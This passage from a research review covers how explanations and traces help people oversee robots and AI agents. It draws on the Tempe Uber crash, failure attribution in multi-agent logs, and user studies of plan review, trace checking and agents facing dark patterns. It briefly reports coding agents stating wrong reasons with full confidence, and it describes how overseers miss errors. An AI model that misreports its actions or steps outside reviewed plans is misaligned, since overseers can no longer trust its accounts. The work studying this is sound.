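| System | Answer contains the root cause | Answer contains a false statement | Average time |
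|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR, which picks one explainer | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
| All five explainers, with a language model merging their answers | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |
| One language model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |

Asking every explainer identified the cause nearly as often as HEXAR did, but it also produced many false statements. In one case, the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger. The merged answer included this cause, but also a false claim that the robot's plan had been faulty. This result counts against the simplest way to route questions in Winikoff's design, at least if explainers with nothing useful to contribute answer anyway.

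HEXAR picked the wrong explainer only once. The planner had left out a trip to the living room, and the user asked why the robot didn't go there. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which had no information because the robot never tried to navigate there. One error is too few to show a pattern, but it is the kind Winikoff's analysis predicts for actions not taken.

The test of HEXAR was easier than tracing a cause through several modules, because the researchers assigned each situation to one relevant module and HEXAR always consulted one explainer. In the collision with the nurse, no module failed. The selector would probably choose the motion module's explainer, which would report that the list showed no person, and HEXAR would trace the cause no further.

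### Checking each part and settling disagreements

A system could also look for such problems while it is running. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, describes an architecture in which the parts of a machine explain themselves to one another as well as to people. It works in three stages:

1. The software translates each subsystem's output into a shared symbolic language. For example, thousands of laser readings might become "large object, ahead, moving right".
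2. A reasonableness monitor around each subsystem compares this description with rules and commonsense knowledge. It judges whether the description is reasonable and gives its reasons.
3. An explanation synthesizer looks for conflicts between the subsystems' accounts. It settles them with a ranked list of priorities, such as passenger safety, and produces a tree of reasons that a person can question.

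Suppose the hospital robot's perception module reports a linen cart moving at walking pace with nobody near it. Each part of the report is possible on its own, but a cart needs someone to push it, so the monitor marks the report as unreasonable. The laser data suggest a pair of legs behind the cart, while the motion module reports that the way is clear. If people's safety ranks above punctuality, the synthesizer accepts the laser data and the robot slows down.

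*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An internal explanation gives the reasons for one subsystem's behaviour, and the subsystem uses it to justify that behaviour to the others. A system explanation is a mostly causal account of the whole event, assembled from the internal explanations. The collision with the nurse has two good internal explanations but no system explanation.

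If the shared language contains only "person" and "no person", the translation will drop the 15% estimate just as the perception module's list did. Because the ranking makes the robot always act on the most alarming account, the robot will also stop often for people who aren't there, and its designers may then be tempted to make it ignore some alarms.

Gilpin tested the architecture on a simulation of a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, and on existing driving data with inserted errors. The thesis reports that the synthesizer made failure detection more robust. However, the tests used a simplified model of a car, and a researcher who inserts errors knows what kind to expect, so unanticipated faults would be a harder test.

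Gilpin also tested whether a monitor could learn new rules, using a small robot car and coloured cones that stood for traffic lights. The car drove through 15 sequences of cones three times each. The monitor correctly treated single errors as exceptions and repeated ones as new rules. Gilpin points out that learning rules this way could be dangerous on a real road, because a car that often saw ambulances drive through red lights might learn that it could too. A person would need to check each new rule.

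### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It had radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software registered.

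| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
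| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency, but the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors followed the pedestrian until the impact, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. It predicted an object's path from the object's label and previously detected positions. Each time the label changed, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object and discarded her old positions. It could not calculate a speed from one position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted longer, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle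 would continue along the next lane.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough to predict that she would cross, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her observed speed, but only if her label had stayed the same long enough.

The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but the software did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the second had passed, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. Its designers had not let it brake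 hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

If an investigator had asked this car why it didn't stop, the first answer would have been that it was holding back emergency braking. Further questions would have led to the late recognition of the emergency, then to the wrong predictions, and finally to the discarded positions. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a selector like HEXAR's, which first looks for a failed module, would have found none.

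Gilpin calls failed communication between subsystems the root cause of the crash. The discarded history fits this description, but the NTSB also found causes outside the software. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed how operators behaved. It also kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off while its own software was driving. A full explanation must therefore include people as well as modules. MIT CSAIL's *The Car Can Explain!*, a research project on vehicles that people and machines control together, counts the human operator as one of the system's parts.

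### Which signal could have helped

The alert came too late, 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded from braking tests at the site that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, that is, by about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software did not recognise the emergency until about 1.2 seconds before impact. An alert at that moment might have led the operator to brake and reduce the force of the impact, but probably not in time to stop.

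The most useful earlier signal was the changing label. By 3.8 seconds before impact, the label was changing for the third time. If the car had then announced an unidentified object ahead on the left, the operator would have had about 1.7 seconds to look up, find the pedestrian and brake. This might have been enough, but only if the operator still took such alerts seriously. The NTSB's account does not show how often labels changed on harmless trips. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so one false alert per trip would have meant about 50,000 false alerts before the crash.

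The part of the software that predicted paths could have made better use of the same information, because it needed no time to look up. It only had to treat the "vehicle", the "unknown object" and the "bicycle" as one object moving steadily towards the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much keeping the positions contributed.

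Volvo's simulation suggests that a separate safety system could also have helped without any explanation. The car's original equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulated variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. However, the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

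Explaining the label changes to Uber's engineers weeks earlier might have helped most. On earlier trips, operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. If an engineer had asked why the car predicted that one of them was standing still, the answer could have revealed the discarded positions when nobody was in danger. The hospital could do the same with its robot's near misses if it keeps the records.

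### Finding the fault among language-model agents

Language-model agents in a multi-agent system write to one another in sentences, so the system already has a record of much of what passes between its parts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find the mistake that made a task fail by reading such a record. They call this failure attribution.

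They define a decisive error as a step that turns failure into success if someone corrects it and the later steps adjust accordingly. In symbols, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the sequence of steps $\tau$ ends in failure and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same sequence with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

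If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 agent systems. The tasks were practical questions that often required searching the web or reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, identifying the responsible agent and step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled these through discussion.

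The researchers then gave the records to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in three ways. It could read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the record contained the mistake. The following figures are averages over two types of agent system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Finds the right agent | Finds the right step |
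|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Reading the whole record at once works best for finding the agent, probably because the model can compare what all the agents did. For finding the step, it does worse than guessing, since models of that generation often overlooked details in long texts. Even the best method for finding the step is barely better than chance. With the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

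Combining two methods helped somewhat. In the hand-built system, the model first read the whole record to choose an agent, then checked that agent's steps one by one. This approach found the right step in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone, but processed about 70% more text. Two models designed for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not do consistently better than GPT-4o. These models are now old, so the figures show how hard the task was in early 2025 and may understate what current models can do.

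The definition of a decisive error also simplifies some failures. Suppose a planner leaves a requirement out of its brief, an executor writes code that fits the brief, and a verifier who can read the full requirements approves it. Correcting either the planner's or the verifier's mistake would save the task, but the definition counts only the planner's as decisive because it came first. A designer may find it easier to improve the verifier, which could also catch other planners' mistakes. A record of messages can also omit what drove an agent's decision, and no method for reading the record can recover it.

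Automated help matters because people cannot read everything that large groups of agents write. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on an incident in which agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one a minute would need almost 1,200 hours to read them all.

Even an inaccurate method can reduce this work. In the hand-built system, a model that read the whole record at once came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of cases, so a person could start reading near the step it picked. All three methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual cases. The hospital could use them to decide which agent to improve first, but not to establish which agent sent a particular patient the wrong medicine.

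## Whether explanations help people intervene well

An explanation that helps an engineer trace a fault the next day may not help an operator who has twenty seconds to veto a route. A useful explanation for the operator leads them to step in when the system is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Researchers call this pattern appropriate reliance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) distinguishes reliance, what a person does with a system's output, from trust, an attitude towards the system.

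### Counting good and bad interventions

Suppose the hospital tests three displays on the same 100 proposed routes, 20 of which are unsafe. One display shows only the route. Another adds a fluent paragraph in its favour. The third shows the objects that the route planner relied on, next to the camera picture. The results, which are invented, might be:

| | Route only | Fluent reasons | Signals beside camera picture |
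|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Operators satisfied with the display | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| Routes approved | 82 | 94 | 76 |
| Unsafe routes stopped, of 20 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Safe routes stopped, of 80 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Trust, satisfaction and approval are highest with the fluent reasons, but operators using that display let 15 unsafe routes through. The share of correct decisions is also misleading. It rises from 82% with the route alone to 84% with the fluent reasons because most routes are safe and operators stop fewer of them needlessly. The hospital therefore needs to weigh the last two rows against each other. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm and an unsafe route let through counts as 50, the total is 508 for the route alone, 751 for the fluent reasons and 208 for the signals. The hospital can fill in those two rows only if it knows which routes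 were unsafe.

Fluent reasons can have this effect because they may not reflect how the system made its decision. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) use "justification" to mean an argument that a decision is right, which need not be connected to how the system made that decision.

### Experiments with robots and game agents

Some of the most encouraging results come from operators of unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), 30 people directed a mixed group of vehicles with help from a software agent. For each mission, the agent recommended a best and a second-best plan. Everyone used three displays for eight missions each. The simplest showed the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also added its predictions and uncertainty.

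The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants made better choices as the display showed more information, without an increase in workload or response time. In this study, trust rose along with performance. The participants had information that could prove the agent wrong, so they could check its displayed reasoning against what they knew.

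Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied people without robotics training who had to work out why a household robot had failed to pick up or place an object, and how to fix it. The explanations that helped most described the circumstances of the failure and the steps the robot had already completed. In the hospital, "cannot reach the ward" would be less useful than "route found, lift called, lift door blocked by a cart". The people in the study already knew that something had gone wrong, so their task was easier than that of an operator who also has to notice the failure.

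Reward decomposition, which splits an agent's value estimates into types of reward, did less well on its own. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars for each type of predicted reward, one saw maps of what the agent was attending to, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group with both described the agent's workings significantly better than the group with neither. The study tested how well people understood the agent and didn't ask them to decide whether to overrule it.

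### Why an explanation can make people accept errors

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the people were. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering law school admission test questions. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, as the fluent reasons do in the hospital example.

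Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the suggestion much easier than solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they were paid more for correct answers. On this account, many explanations fail because they don't make the answer easier to check.

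The hospital's operator faces the same trade-off. Suppose 2% of routes are unsafe, each unsafe route loses 100 points, and a second of the operator's time is worth 0.1 points. A check that always catches the problem saves 2 points per route on average. If checking against the building map takes a minute, it uses up 6 points of the operator's time, so it makes sense to approve without checking, even before approval fatigue sets in. If the display puts the doubtful object beside the camera picture and the check takes five seconds, it uses up half a point and is worth doing. A paragraph of reasons that takes 15 seconds to read and doesn't shorten the one-minute check makes things worse by using up another 1.5 points.

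The second account fits signals between modules better, because a person can often compare a signal with something else. An operator can check the perception module's list against the camera picture, and the planner's route against the corridors that the porters have closed. When the operator has no second source, the first account fits better. If the planner reports that the lift is less crowded and there is no camera in the lift, the operator can only judge whether the reason is plausible. These conclusions are inferences, since neither team studied signals between modules.

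### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Language-model agents often write a plan before they start, which a person can check. A study by He and colleagues tested how well this works, with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions one at a time, do both, or do neither.

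People also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Averaging the published figures for the two groups that could not edit plans shows that they trusted correct and flawed plans equally often, about 87% of the time. The people who could edit were no better at telling which plans to trust, which suggests that the problem wasn't just that the others had little reason to look closely at plans they could not change.

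Editing did not reliably improve the results either. On a 5-point scale, the average quality of correct plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 when people could edit them, so some people intervened when they should not have. In an alarm-setting task, 95% and 89% of outcomes were correct in the groups that could not edit, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups that could.

One flaw arose between the planning and execution stages. The user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both in a single step. The execution stage turned each step into exactly one action, so it carried out only one of the transactions. The plan was readable and a tutorial had explained this rule, yet at least 80% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. The task never succeeded without editing, and succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time with it. People can read a signal correctly and still miss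 a flaw like this if they forget what the receiving module will do with the signal.

People did better when the fault appeared as a concrete choice. In a travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people correct individual actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among those who could not edit plans, and from 3% to 22% among those who could. Most people still got the wrong trip, even though they could easily check an itinerary by comparing it with the request line by line.

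### Treating the plan as a record of what happened

An agent might not follow its own plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The paper cites five who judged the finished work partly by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One read the plan and looked at the result but did not care what the agent did in between.

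The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly, and reviewed the results. Many relied on tests and skimmed the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and just as confident when it was wrong. Another gave two different agents the same instructions and felt safer when they agreed. This check takes little effort, but it is a poor one if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

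These are reasonable ways to save time, and the interviews do not show how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the researchers. The risk of missing a problem is clearest when an action leaves no mark on the finished product. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent may run commands, open files or install other software, and that the effects may never appear in the code it writes. Similarly, a hospital operator who approves a robot's route and later sees that the medicines arrived does not know whether the robot left the route and crossed an isolation ward.

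### Checking the record afterwards

Agents also keep a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons, which people can check when a task is finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser and lets people edit its plans, take over the browser and approve important actions.

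In the initial study, people used the ordinary interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. People noticed this in three of the six but still did not reach the right answer. The list of steps contained the information, but it was so long and repetitive that people could easily miss small errors with large effects.

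The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. It is more plausible because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without revealing that it misread the page.

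In the final study, the team built the checklist into the full trace, linked each item to the evidence, and compared this display with the ordinary interface. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
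| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, and people who missed an error were more confident with the new display. The study had so few answers that it would probably not have detected even an increase from 13 to 18 wrong answers caught, and its estimates for time and confidence are very uncertain. People could search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

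The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Changing the layout would not fix this. The hospital's display would have the same problem if it ticked "corridor clear" because the perception module had listed nobody there. A tick based on a separate laser reading would be better evidence that the corridor was clear.

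### Watching an agent at work

People may also have to oversee agents on websites designed to mislead. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes and false claims of urgency. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight done by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They watched recordings of the agent and could let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what it was doing.

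People who oversaw the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. The paper reports 14 improvements in its text, but its table shows 10. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the figures for individual designs are rough. The comparison can't separate the person's contribution from the agent's. Operator had avoided 11 of the designs without help in an earlier test, so the agent's own caution may explain some of the improvement.

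The other five designs are more informative about oversight, because in the earlier test Operator had stopped and asked the user what to do. Overseers avoided these designs about 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. But overseers did worse than people working alone on the design that hid the fact that registration was optional, avoiding it 25% of the time compared with 40%. Even an agent that stops at the right moment can therefore get the wrong answer from a person who doesn't know what to look for.

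Overseers tended to look only at what the agent was looking at, and some inspected only the product or browser tab it had chosen. Overseers reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. When they avoided a trap, it was often because they had ended the task over something unexpected, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent did what it did, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Reasons could have helped. In the earlier test, two other agents wrote that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, and left it ticked. An overseer who read that sentence could have quickly unticked the box. The explanation makes checking easy because it names one thing on the screen that the person can look at and change.

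### Which studies cover signals between modules

Most of these experiments explain a system's final answer or recommendation. Only a few show people anything that one part of a system passes to another.

| Study | What people saw | Signal between modules? |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons and predictions behind recommended plans | No |
| Das and colleagues | The failed step, its circumstances and the steps before it | Partly; it shows where a sequence broke |
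| Anderson and colleagues | Predicted rewards by type | Partly; separate modules would send such numbers to an arbitrator, but here they came from one agent |
| Bansal and colleagues; Vasconcelos and colleagues | Reasons for a suggested answer | No |
| He and colleagues | The plan that the planning stage passes to the execution stage | Yes, but with no explanation of its effect |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The agent's steps, requirements and assumptions | Partly; people used them to judge a final answer |
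| Tang and colleagues | The agent's plan and its actions on screen | No |

None of these experiments gave people a translation of a learned code, or a message together with a statement of what the receiving module would do with it. The evidence for explaining signals therefore comes mostly from related problems.

The hospital could run the missing experiment in a simulator. It would plant faults at the boundaries between modules, for example by deleting a person from the perception module's list, and mix the faulty deliveries with faultless ones. Half the operators would see only the proposed route. The others would also see the list, the camera picture and a line such as "the motion module will not slow down here". The hospital would count how many faults each group caught and how many faultless deliveries it stopped. To reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 70% of faults caught, the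 hospital would need about 90 planted faults for each display, nearly four times as many as the wrong answers Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used.

### How much to explain, and when

The right amount of explanation depends on how long the person has to use it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, people took nearly four minutes on average to judge an answer. The hospital robot gives its operator twenty seconds to veto a daytime route. Reading 80 words at an ordinary speed would take all twenty seconds, leaving no time to look at the camera picture. Sellner and colleagues found the same limit with their assembly robots, where extra information eventually took more time to absorb than it saved.

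The purpose of the explanation depends on the autonomy level. At night the robot waits for approval, so the operator can look at several signals, as long as the delay does less harm than a bad route would. By day, the display should show the one signal that would change the route if it were wrong, next to information the operator can check it against. At higher levels, the robot has already acted by the time the operator reads the explanation, which can only help someone correct the next delivery.

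*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, separates transparency, which means disclosing information, from explanation, which means clarifying it. The robot is transparent if it displays a 0.7 probability that a bed is in the way, and it explains that figure if it adds that the planner would keep the direct route at a probability below 0.3. In simulations, the effects of both depended on how closely the person and the agent had to work together. Early evidence also suggested that people judge an agent's reliability more accurately when they act jointly with it, so operators may learn some of what they need from shared work rather than from a display.

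Verhagen also studied agents that decide whether a person or the machine should make a morally sensitive decision. People preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. This added responsibility may make operators take a decision more seriously, but the finding does not show that they decide better, and people may disagree about which moral decision was right. For firefighting, Verhagen designed a robot that proposes and explains one intermediate destination at a time while driving towards it, so each explanation is short and concerns a choice the person can still change.

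Users of software agents also want to hear from them only at certain points. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), six participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two others wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. These preferences help predict when an interruption will annoy people, but they may conflict with what catches errors. The most common worry in the *Hedwig* survey, shared by 13 of the 21 users, was subtle bugs that pass review, and such bugs can easily arise between milestones.
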